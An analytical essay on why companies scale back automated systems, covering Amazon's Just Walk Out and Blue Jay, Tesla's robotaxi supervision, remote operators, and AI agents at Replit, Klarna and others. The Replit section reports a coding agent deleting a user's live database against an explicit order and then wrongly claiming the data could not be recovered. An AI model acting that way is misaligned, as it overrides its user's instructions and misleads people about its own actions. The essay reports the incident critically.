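Amazon promised shoppers that its Just Walk Out system would let them take what they wanted and leave without queuing. Ceiling cameras and shelf sensors would work out what each person had taken, and the system would charge them automatically. It debuted in a Seattle convenience store in 2018, and Amazon later installed it in larger grocery stores (Day, 2024, *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system*). In April 2024, Amazon said it was removing the system from the 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods stores in the United States that used it (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*).

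Amazon's stated reason was that people on a big weekly shop wanted to see a running total, find products and check their discounts. The replacement was the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen that let them do all of that and still skip the checkout.

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey that the carts would always be cheaper. Their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area it has to cover. If a 30,000-square-foot supermarket makes 1,000 sales a day and a 1,000-square-foot airport shop makes 500, the system has to cover 30 square feet per daily sale in the supermarket and two in the airport shop. A supermarket sale is usually larger, but probably not 15 times as large.

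Other costs also grew with the size of the shop. Amazon was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh stores, and a spokesman told Del Rey that these changes would have required significant retraining for Just Walk Out but less for the carts. Will Glaser, who ran a rival checkout company, said in PYMNTS's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot* that staff had to keep every item in its proper place for the system to work, and that the cost of this labour outweighed any savings. He was selling an alternative, so his estimate deserves some caution.

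The system stayed in use where shops were small and busy. Amazon (2024) counted more than 140 locations run by other companies, including stadiums, airports and hospitals. By 2026, Amazon counted more than 360 in five countries, plus break rooms in over 40 of its own warehouses. This is the best evidence for an economic cause, because the technology spread in one kind of shop while Amazon removed it from another, even though its faults were much the same in both.

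In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its own checkout-free shops, all 15 remaining Go stores, along with 57 Fresh stores (Fortune, 2026). It said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them. Its results for the last quarter of 2025 included $610 million of write-downs, mainly on physical stores. That sum is not a measure of what Just Walk Out cost. The Fresh stores had been due to lose the system nearly two years earlier, and they closed anyway, so the checkout technology was probably not their main problem.

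### What the reviewers in India did

The removal revived a dispute about how much of the work people had been doing. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2023 that the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon's target was 20 to 50, and that Amazon said the share of sales needing review had since fallen.

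Theo Wayt, who reported the 70 percent figure, told KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI* that it counted reviews, which could include somebody picking up an item and putting it back. One sale could produce several reviews and another none, so the figure doesn't support the conclusion many people drew from it, that workers in India were watching shoppers live and ringing up 70 percent of purchases.

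Amazon said that its staff labelled video to train the system and did not watch live video to generate receipts. Kumar told Del Rey that when the system's confidence in a purchase fell below a threshold, a person might check a recording before the customer got a receipt. He said this happened for a small share of receipts but would not give a number. He agreed that staff had labelled a large share of early transactions in the big stores, but said they did it afterwards, for training. He said the 700 figure "sounds high".

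The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggested. The Information wrote that Amazon disputed the number of staff in India but acknowledged that they validated some transactions. It remains unknown how many of the reviews affected a receipt. If most did, the system's record of accurate bills reflected the work of both the cameras and the reviewers, much as a robotaxi's record can include the work of a safety monitor.

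The cameras, shelf sensors and software training are more likely than the reviews to have made the system too expensive. Suppose each review took two minutes and the reviewer earned $3 an hour. At the disputed rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, reviewing would cost 7 cents a sale, compared with half a cent at the top of Amazon's target range. A cashier who earns $18 an hour and spends three minutes on a large basket costs 90 cents, so Amazon would still spend much less on labour even at the disputed rate.

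### Blue Jay

In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted robotic arms that combined three workstations into one. Amazon wrote in its launch announcement that, at a test site in South Carolina, Blue Jay could already handle about 75 percent of the types of item the company stores. Amazon also said Blue Jay would become a core technology for same-day delivery and bring employees "even safer work", mainly by sparing them from reaching and lifting.

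Amazon shelved its Blue Jay warehouse robot in January 2026, according to a Business Insider report summarised in TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). People familiar with the project blamed cost, difficulty manufacturing the robot and problems putting it into use. Jacobs adds in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* that the ceiling mounting complicated installation. On 25 February, Amazon added a note to its launch announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations.

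The reported reasons all belong in the formula's first term, but the evidence is thinner than for Kroger. Amazon had announced only one test site, so outsiders can't compare busy sites with quiet ones, and the reasons come from unnamed sources. Amazon's plan to reuse parts of the technology in a robot that stands on the floor adds a little support, since we would expect that if the ceiling was the expensive part.

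Nobody could have predicted any of this from the 75 percent figure, because it measures the share of item types, not the share of picks. People might handle only 5 percent of picks if the remaining quarter of the range sells slowly, or half if it includes the bestsellers. The robot could be cheap to run in the first case but too expensive to be worth running in the second.

Amazon later described Blue Jay as a prototype, but had not made this clear at the launch, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. The safety claim was therefore about work that a prototype had barely begun to do. The cancellation means Amazon will never collect the operating data needed to test the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim was false.

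### When a safety problem looks like a cost

An operator can give an honest economic reason for a cutback that a hazard caused. In the invented robot arm example, an engineer might find that the arm swings too close to the people beside it, so the company halves its speed. The arm then makes half as many picks, and the cost per pick rises from 8.2 to 14.2 cents, as it would if orders had halved. The company scraps the arm because a worker is cheaper. The accounts would look the same in both cases, but here the company would have kept the arm if it had been safe at full speed.

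Most precautions in a warehouse become expenses like this. Fortune (2024) reports that Amazon kept one group of robot arms in a fenced-off area of a Tennessee warehouse, and Amazon describes mobile robots that carry goods across a restricted floor. Fences take up space that could hold stock. Fortune (2022) reports that Proteus, a robot designed to move among people, waits whenever somebody steps into its path. It therefore makes fewer trips on a crowded floor. Extra staff to watch a machine add to the wage bill. An outsider can find the hazard only by asking why the robot was slow, or why it needed the fence or the extra worker.

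Injuries are harder to find in the accounts because they cost employers little per task. Suppose 100 full-time workers suffer six injuries a year, each costing their employer $30,000. The cost is 90 cents per hour worked, or less than 0.4 cents a pick at the speed of the worker in the table. A robot that raised the injury rate by half would add about 0.2 cents a pick while saving 2.3 cents. The company would make more money while more people got hurt, so a robot's commercial survival is poor evidence that it is safe.

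Studies of Amazon's warehouses disagree about whether this happens. In 2020 Will Evans, a journalist at Reveal, reported from internal company records that serious injuries were more than 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses than at conventional ones from 2016 to 2019. Amazon has said its rates look high because it records injuries thoroughly and is careful not to send people back to work too soon. That could explain a gap between Amazon and its competitors, but not one between two groups of Amazon warehouses unless they kept their records differently.

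Amazon has also published contrary figures, saying that in 2022 its robotic sites had a recordable injury rate 15 percent lower than its other sites, and a rate of lost-time injuries 18 percent lower. Evans's figures cover different years and use different measures, so both could be accurate. Neither comparison isolates the robots' effect on injuries, because robotic sites may also be larger, handle smaller goods or set faster quotas.

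In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of injuries at Amazon's fulfilment centres, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that severe injuries were about 40 percent lower with robots, but less severe ones were about 77 percent higher. A plausible reason is that robots take over the walking and heavy lifting and leave people to repeat the same few movements faster. If so, Blue Jay might have made lifting safer, as Amazon promised, and still caused more of the less severe injuries, such as sore wrists.

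The federal injury records list each warehouse separately, so researchers could also use them to check whether Kroger tended to close the warehouses with higher injury rates. There are 56 ways to choose three warehouses from eight, so a random choice would have a 1 in 56 chance of picking the three with the highest injury rates. If those were the three that closed, Kroger's economic explanation would need to be re-examined.

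## Checking where the human went in Tesla's robotaxis

Shoppers in Amazon's checkout-free stores couldn't see the people who reviewed their purchases, and robotaxi passengers may likewise be unable to see the people supervising their car. Even when the driver's seat is empty, someone may be in the passenger seat with a stop button, in a car behind, or at a desk in another state. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, is a useful case because the company has moved the staff who supervise its cars several times since June 2025, and has also changed where the cars may drive.

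### Five places for a supervisor

The times in this table are rough estimates for an alert person.

| Arrangement | What the person can see | How fast the person can act | What an outsider can observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's seat | The road, the mirrors and the dashboard | About a second, with full control | The person, but not how closely they are watching |
| Front passenger seat | Almost the same, with worse mirrors | About a second, but perhaps only to stop the car | The person, but not always the stop button |
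| Following car | Traffic around the robotaxi, but not what is just in front of it | One to two seconds with a radio link to the brakes; otherwise only after the robotaxi has stopped | The car, but usually not who is in it or what controls they have |
| Remote monitoring with a stop command | Camera images, a fraction of a second late | One to two seconds, if the person is watching that car | Almost nothing |
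| Remote assistance on request | Camera images, once the car has asked for help | Several seconds or more | A car that hesitates or stops, which it may do for other reasons |

If a person in the driver's seat takes one second to react, a car at 35 mph travels 51 feet before it starts to brake. A remote monitor also has to wait for the video to arrive and for the stop command to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Motional, another robotaxi developer, put those delays at 300 and 80 milliseconds on its own link. With the same delays, a remotely monitored car would start to brake after about 71 feet. At 65 mph, the two distances are 95 and 132 feet.

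Attention is probably a bigger problem than delay. If one person watches ten cars in turn, a hazard has a 90 percent chance of starting while that person is looking at a different car. A stop command also can't steer the car. Stopping is usually safe on a city street, but on a highway it can leave the car in the path of a lorry.

Remote assistants respond to requests from the car rather than watching it continuously. Aurora's remote staff can only give its trucks information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company replies that Senator Markey published in March 2026. Waymo said in its reply that the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds". A car at 35 mph travels about 257 feet in five seconds, so it has to avoid collisions by itself.

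### From the passenger seat to the driver's seat

Tesla launched its Austin service on 22 June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year*. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* reports that the employee kept a finger ready on a button that would stop the car, and that the cars used only slower surface streets. On 1 September Tesla expanded the service to highways and strengthened supervision by moving the employee behind the wheel.

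Higher speeds are a good reason to want somebody at the wheel. But Electrek pointed to another possible reason: a Texas law setting stricter requirements for driverless cars took effect that day. Electrek argued that with a supervisor in the driver's seat, Tesla's system counted as driver assistance and didn't have to meet those requirements.

The shared date fits both explanations, but where the monitors sat later might help distinguish them. According to a January 2026 article republished by Techyes, they sat in the passenger seat in Austin and the driver's seat in San Francisco. If that is right, Tesla had either moved its Austin monitors back or put them behind the wheel only for highway trips. Neither fits a law that effectively required a person behind the wheel on every trip, so speed looks like the better explanation. But the evidence is a single sentence in the article, which may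 describe the arrangement at launch rather than in January.

### What the January video shows

On 22 January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first Austin rides "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only "a few" of the cars would be unsupervised at first and that their share would rise, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026).

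A video posted the same day shows two robotaxis in Austin, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* concluded that the black cars "undoubtedly" carried safety monitors ready to intervene. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reached the same conclusion a day later, but it relied on the same video and on Electrek's article, so the two articles rest on one observation.

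The video is good evidence that cars followed those two robotaxis. We can only infer that Tesla employees were inside the cars, that they were supervising, and that they could stop the robotaxis. The first two are likely, given how closely the cars followed and how carefully Musk worded his post. The third is much less certain, because the followers may have had a remote stop button or may have been there to collect a robotaxi that got stuck. Without a button, they could not have prevented a crash.

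Two followed cars on one day also can't show that Tesla followed every unsupervised ride. If it had followed half of them, there would still be a one in four chance that two rides picked at random were both followed. It is unclear when the practice ended. In March, Electrek (2026) praised Waymo for running without "chase cars", which implies that Tesla still used them, but this is weak evidence.

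Tesla's reply to Markey, dated 26 March, doesn't mention the in-car monitors, though Markey had asked only about remote staff. Tesla wrote that it had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. For the first seven months of that period, an employee sat in a front seat on the public rides. Calling the service "fully autonomous" may be fair if the software did all the driving, but, as with Aurora's observer, the label doesn't show what the employee was there to do.

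### From a few cars to Cybercabs

The unsupervised service grew slowly at first. Tesla launched in Houston in April with two vehicles in a small area, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). On 3 June Tesla announced that its unsupervised service covered the "entire Austin Metro area", though customers in the city sometimes waited more than 30 minutes for a car (Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026)).

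That announcement described the area but not the number of unsupervised cars. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026) that a presentation by Austin officials put Tesla's fleet at about 50 vehicles and Waymo's at more than 250. *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin* (Miller, 2026) put the active unsupervised fleet at 13 to 20. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, cited a count of about 20 from Robotaxi Tracker, a community-run site. If these counts are comparable, 26 to 40 percent of Tesla's Austin cars were running without a monitor. The true share may have been higher, since trackers miss cars.

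In August the tracker's creator described two weeks of observations suggesting that no Austin robotaxi still had a monitor, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Bonk (2026) was similarly cautious in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*. The strength of this evidence depends on how many rides people logged. If 10 percent of rides still had a monitor, a sample of 30 rides would include none about 4 percent of the time. If 5 percent did, it would include none 21 percent of the time. More rides without a monitor in the car would strengthen the evidence, but they could not rule out a remote monitor.

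Tesla's mileage figures also suggest a larger fleet. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That is roughly 15,000 miles a day over those six weeks. In February, Waymo's figures worked out to about 190 miles per car per day. At that rate, Tesla would have needed nearly 80 cars across all its cities. James describes the miles as driven without monitors in the vehicle, so the total may include miles driven with another car following.

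Also on 3 September, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. These have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a person on board couldn't take over. They have only two seats, and a human monitor would take up one of them. The service began in limited areas. The next day, NHTSA said that it was "evaluating the situation". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that federal standards generally require the missing controls and that Tesla had announced no exemption.

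By 14 November, Tesla was selling the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990, with a $299 monthly subscription for autonomy, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A private owner can't take over the driving, so any human help with it has to come from outside the car.

### Did Tesla give up highways?

In September 2026 a rider in north Austin booked a Cybercab for a trip that normally takes about 10 minutes by highway, and it took 70. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis couldn't use highways. Other riders thought the cars also avoided level railway crossings, which would explain why this one went so far south to find a bridge, so the highway restriction probably accounts for only part of the extra hour.

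A year earlier, Tesla's Austin robotaxis had used highways with a monitor behind the wheel.

| Date | Person in the car in Austin | Highways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Front passenger seat | No |
| September 2025 | Driver's seat | Yes |
| January 2026 | None in a few cars; passenger seat in the others, by one account | Unclear |
| June 2026 | None in about 13 to 20 cars | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Apparently none | Unclear |
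| September 2026 | None | No |

The change between September 2025 and September 2026 is consistent with Tesla narrowing the operating conditions in exchange for removing the human monitor, but the table has too little information between those dates to prove it. Highway access ended between 1 September 2025 and mid-September 2026, and these accounts don't give the date of the last highway ride. Tesla may have kept each car off highways once it lost its monitor, so that access shrank as the unsupervised fleet grew. Or it may have closed highways to every car months earlier, for an unrelated reason. A video dated July 2026 of a monitored robotaxi on an Austin highway would make the exchange much more likely.

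Basenor's statement that the June expansion covered "I-35 corridors" is weak evidence against this, because I-35 is a freeway. The phrase probably describes where riders could be picked up, since a corridor can mean the neighbourhoods beside a road and the same sentence lists suburbs and the airport.

I think the exchange is the most likely explanation, mainly because speed was also the best reason for putting the monitor behind the wheel. Lambert's report is the latest good evidence on highways as of December 2026, and Tesla may have changed its policy since. Until there is evidence that it has, the million unsupervised miles are best read as evidence about surface streets.

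### Caution, law or appearances?

Techyes reports that Musk said the monitors were there only because Tesla was "paranoid about safety", not because the technology was deficient. TeslaMagz, a fan magazine, reports that Elluswamy called the difference between supervised and unsupervised modes "primarily legal, not technical".

Electrek interpreted the same facts differently, asking why Tesla would need somebody in a following car if the system were ready to drive without supervision. It also argued that Musk's announcements were meant to support Tesla's share price, which rose as much as 4 percent that day.

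Musk's and Electrek's explanations conflict less than they seem to. A company with few unsupervised miles can't yet know how often its software makes rare, serious mistakes, so it may sensibly keep a monitor even if the software is very good. The monitor is a precaution, and it also shows that the company isn't sure how safe the software is. The share price could explain why Musk announced the change as he did, but it is a poor explanation for having other cars follow the robotaxis. Those cars cost money and undercut the announcement once somebody filmed them.

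Tesla also had a technical reason to act in January. Hurd writes that the company had recently changed its driver-assistance software to keep trying to recover from errors that would once have made it hand control to the driver. The software kept trying in this way twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York that a Tesla completed without a human taking over. Hurd still expected the monitors to stay in the following cars as long as the software had limits.

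Elluswamy's legal explanation fits California, where Tesla had not applied for a permit to test without safety drivers by January 2026, but not Austin's highways. Waymo carried passengers on Austin's freeways with nobody behind the wheel until its November pause, so Texas law evidently allowed it. Tesla must have had another reason to stay off them, and a limit in the software or in Tesla's evidence for it seems most likely.

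Tesla could test Musk's explanation by publishing what the monitors did. If they were only a precaution, they should almost never have had to press the stop button or take the wheel. (The nine crashes that Bloomberg News mentions for six months of 2025 can't settle this, because they leave out the crashes that monitors prevented.)

### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026 Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help the vehicles, and none would say. The six that run passenger services or are developing them disclosed some other details in their replies and in later correspondence with his office.

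| Company | What remote staff can do | Staffing | One-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | About 70 on duty for more than 3,000 cars | 150 milliseconds from US sites, 250 from the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, and drive it at up to 10 mph | Sites in Austin and Palo Alto; number withheld | Withheld |
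| Zoox | Advise and suggest a path | Several US sites; number withheld | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a choice | "Relatively small number" in Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | One site in Las Vegas; number withheld | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US sites; number withheld | 200 milliseconds |

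Tesla's staff have the most control. In its reply, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, which an operator can begin only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. It is meant to let staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That is probably more useful for a Cybercab, since a police officer can't get in and steer it to the kerb. Waymo's 2 mph tool is much more limited, and Waymo wrote in February that it had never used it outside training.

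Tesla also wrote that its operators watch a queue of requests and can't connect to cars whenever they like. If so, in March these operators assisted the cars on request and did not monitor them continuously. The reply doesn't cover people following in other cars, or any team that Tesla might have set up since.

Remote staff can also cause mistakes, so remote help can't be treated simply as an extra layer of safety. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But according to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

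### Four measures to ask for

People per vehicle is the simplest measure, but it has to include everyone who can intervene, wherever they are. Suppose 20 robotaxis are on the road, 10 of them are each followed by a car with two people in it, and four more people work remotely. A company that counted only its remote staff would report 0.2 people per robotaxi, but the full count is 24 people for 20 robotaxis, or 1.2 each, which is more than the one driver in an ordinary taxi.

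A low ratio doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help. Waymo's 70 people provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly trips the company reported. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they could handle nearly two requests per trip. Some of those would be trivial, such as checking whether a passenger had left the car dirty.

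Requests per mile would measure this directly if companies separately counted the requests the car made, those a person answered, and those that changed what the car did. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, so a raw count would make them look more dependent on people than they are. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure requests in the same way, which is a good reason for a common definition. In an older example from Markey's office, a former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, but the two figures may count different things.

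Waymo called its request data a trade secret, saying it would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. That objection is reasonable for a record of every request by street and hour, but much weaker for a yearly average for each city. Motional has already published similar data. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The mix of problems changed, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total fell.

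Response time should be measured from when the car requests help to when it receives a usable answer. The delays in the table cover only the network. If an answer takes five seconds, a one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds is 3 percent of the wait. The slowest answers matter more than the average, so a company should also report the time within which it answers 99 percent of requests. A good monthly average alone could hide long waits during a storm that strands 30 cars at once.

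The share of trips completed without help is the easiest measure for a passenger to understand, but it depends heavily on trip length. If cars need help at random, on average once every 20 miles, about 78 percent of five-mile trips will need none, but only about 61 percent of ten-mile trips. The count should include trips the car abandoned, and "help" should include a stop command or a visit from field staff.

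A cutback can also change these figures without any change in the software. Suppose cars need help once every 20 miles on streets and once every 200 miles on highways, and drive half their miles on each. Overall, they need help about once every 36 miles. If the company takes them off highways, the figure worsens to once every 20 miles. Tesla should therefore report street and highway miles separately, including the highway miles it drove in 2025 with a monitor behind the wheel.

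## Judging cutbacks in software agents

When a 10-minute trip took 70 minutes, riders noticed that Tesla's robotaxis were avoiding highways. Users of a software agent rarely get such an obvious sign. If an agent that used to book flights now only lists them, the user may blame the airline's website or the wording of the request. The provider also has no recall report to file.

### How an agent loses scope

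Most software agents consist mainly of a language model, which decides what to do next, and an ordinary program, which carries out its decisions. If someone asks an agent to book a flight, the program sends the model the request, hidden instructions from the provider and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment form. The model replies with the tool it has chosen and the details to enter. The program checks whether the agent may use the tool in that way, runs it and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step.

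The provider can narrow the agent's scope at several points in this loop.

| Change | Example | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool removed | The provider takes the payment form off the list | A link to the airline instead of a booking |
| Permission narrowed | The agent can read the calendar but no longer edit it | An error, a refusal or instructions for doing it by hand |
| Approval step added | The program waits for the user to confirm before paying | A new button |
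| Usage limited | The program caps bookings at $500 each or ten a day | Nothing, until the user reaches the cap |
| Task sent to a person | Staff take over any change to an existing booking | A longer wait |

Nearly all of a software agent runs on the provider's servers. The app on the user's phone mostly displays text and buttons, so its version number can stay the same while the provider edits the list of tools, rewrites the hidden instructions or swaps the model. The provider can also limit a change to one country, one price plan or 5 percent of accounts, so two people using the app on the same afternoon may have different agents. Employers can often restrict an agent too, so an employee may report a cutback that the provider never made.

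It matters a great deal whether a limit is in the model's instructions or in the program. An instruction never to spend more than $500 works only if the model follows it, while a cap in the program works even when the model tries to spend more, as long as the agent can't find a way around it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit was advertising itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register. Vibe coding is the popular name for building software from plain-English descriptions, which Replit's coding agent does. The claim doesn't specify a version, conditions, supervision or a measured outcome, and it compares Replit only with unnamed rivals.

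Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then produced a message that the data could not be recovered, which was wrong, since Lemkin restored it himself. (An agent's own account of a failure is therefore poor evidence of what happened. The program's logs are much better.)

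Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days the company began separating the databases the agent works on from the live ones customers depend on. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes but not make them.

Safety concerns explain Replit's cutback well. Replit made it days after an incident, and it removed the agent's access to live data while still letting it write code. Replit was also protecting its reputation, since Lemkin's posts had spread widely, but an apology and a refund would have done that with less effort.

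The separation of databases is a limit in the program, whereas Lemkin's order to stop was only an instruction. The change therefore provides no evidence that the model became better at following instructions. A safety claim about the repaired product can cover live databases if the separation works, but it can cover an order to leave something else alone, such as a customer's email account, only if the program enforces that order too.

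### Did Klarna bring people back?

There is little evidence that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved work from its AI system to people, although it is the best-known example of such a cutback. In early 2024 Klarna launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models. Gizmodo reports that the company claimed the assistant handled two-thirds of conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. In its announcement, Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

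In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he wanted customers always to have the option of a human and was recruiting people to provide it.

Fortune counted only two new freelance agents at Klarna when many outlets were calling the hiring a reversal. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new recruits would eventually replace the "few thousand" human agents whom Klarna already used through outside firms. The AI assistant's workload apparently grew. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts it at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents by early 2026. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) notes that Siemiatkowski denied giving up on AI, and these figures support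 him.

The launch claim still needed correcting, because the assistant's two-thirds share of conversations overstated its share of the work. Sacra gives the first month's total as 2.3 million conversations, or about 3,300 for each of the 700 agents the assistant supposedly matched. People handled the remaining 1.15 million, or about 380 each if there were 3,000 of them. On those numbers, the assistant did the work of 700 agents out of 3,700, or about 19 percent. The estimate is rough, since the headcount dates from a year later and some of those agents may have worked part-time, but the assistant was probably getting the short, easy questions.

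Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested Klarna's assistant and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. According to Fortune, he called it a filter. An assistant in that role has few opportunities to do harm. If Klarna now gave it harder cases, such as disputed debts, its good record on easy questions would be weak evidence of how it would handle them.

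### The bank's missing 2,000 calls

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision about its staff, which can easily be mistaken for a decision about its software. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union called the bank's account an "outright lie". It said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

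In August the bank confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs redundant. It said the assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank let the affected staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

The two sides' figures on calls can both be right. A bot might answer 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by 3,000. But even if the bank's figure was accurate, it would justify far fewer than 45 job cuts. Each of the 45 people would have handled about 44 of those calls a week, and each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill a 37.5-hour week. If a typical call took 10 minutes, including the notes afterwards, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people.

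None of these reports describes the bank switching the bot off or narrowing what it could do. The case counts as a cutback only because people stayed to do work the bank had expected to automate. It casts doubt on the bank's estimate of how much labour the bot saved, but does not show how accurately the bot answered the calls it took.

### Orders at the drive-through

McDonald's began testing automated voice ordering at its drive-throughs in 2021. That year, its chief executive told investors that the system got about 85 percent of orders right in ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to help with about a fifth of them. IBM then took over development, and the test grew to more than 100 restaurants. Customers posted videos of wrong orders, including one in which the system added bacon to ice cream.

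In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end its test with IBM and switch the system off by 26 July, according to the trade magazine Restaurant Business. The company said it wanted to explore voice ordering more broadly and still expected to use the technology in future, so it was withdrawing one supplier's system, with about six weeks' notice. McDonald's did not give accuracy or cost as the reason, but judging by the 2021 figures, the system was probably hard to make economical. A worker who may have to step in on one order in five has to keep listening to the other four, so the restaurant saves much less labour than the 80 percent figure implies.

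Taco Bell's case is less clear. By August 2025 its voice ordering system was in more than 500 drive-throughs and had taken about two million orders. In one widely shared video, a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, apparently to get through to a person. Dane Mathews, the chain's head of digital technology, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use the system. He said people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues, and that Taco Bell would advise its restaurants on when to monitor the system or take over.

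Warehouse robots, by contrast, pay best at busy sites. The difference is probably how much delay a failure causes. If a drive-through takes an extra minute to sort out a misunderstood order, one customer loses a minute when nobody is waiting, but nine do when there are eight cars behind. A warehouse can usually put a difficult item aside and continue, but a drive-through can't do that as easily with a car.

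The order for water shows that some cutbacks can take little away from customers. A cap of 50 items per order, with larger orders going to a person, would have stopped that order without making the system any better at recognising a joke. Few customers would notice the cap.

### OpenAI stops taking payments in ChatGPT

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers within a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants, and later baskets with several items. Its safety claim was that users would confirm each step and that the payment authorisation would work only for a specific amount and merchant.

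OpenAI "quietly removed" Instant Checkout from ChatGPT on 4 March 2026, just over five months after launch, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* calls the change a pause and reports that a spokesperson confirmed it after a story in The Information. OpenAI published its own post, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), on 24 March, 20 days after the removal. The post presents the change in its second half, after several paragraphs on better product search. It states that the first version lacked the "level of flexibility" the company wanted, so merchants would use their own checkouts.

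TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after that post. Some partners may have kept it, or the page may have been out of date. Anyone who checked only the documentation would have concluded that nothing had changed.

"Flexibility" is vague, but the other evidence suggests the reasons were economic. According to Retail Systems, Shopify's president said the day before the removal that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. That is roughly one for every 80,000 merchants OpenAI had promised. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists reported difficulties with signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, handling several items at once and connecting loyalty schemes.

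Walmart also found that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The two groups may have wanted different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap, but a retailer with those results would still prefer to send shoppers to its own site. OpenAI earned a fee only on completed purchases, so it had little reason to insist on keeping the checkout inside ChatGPT.

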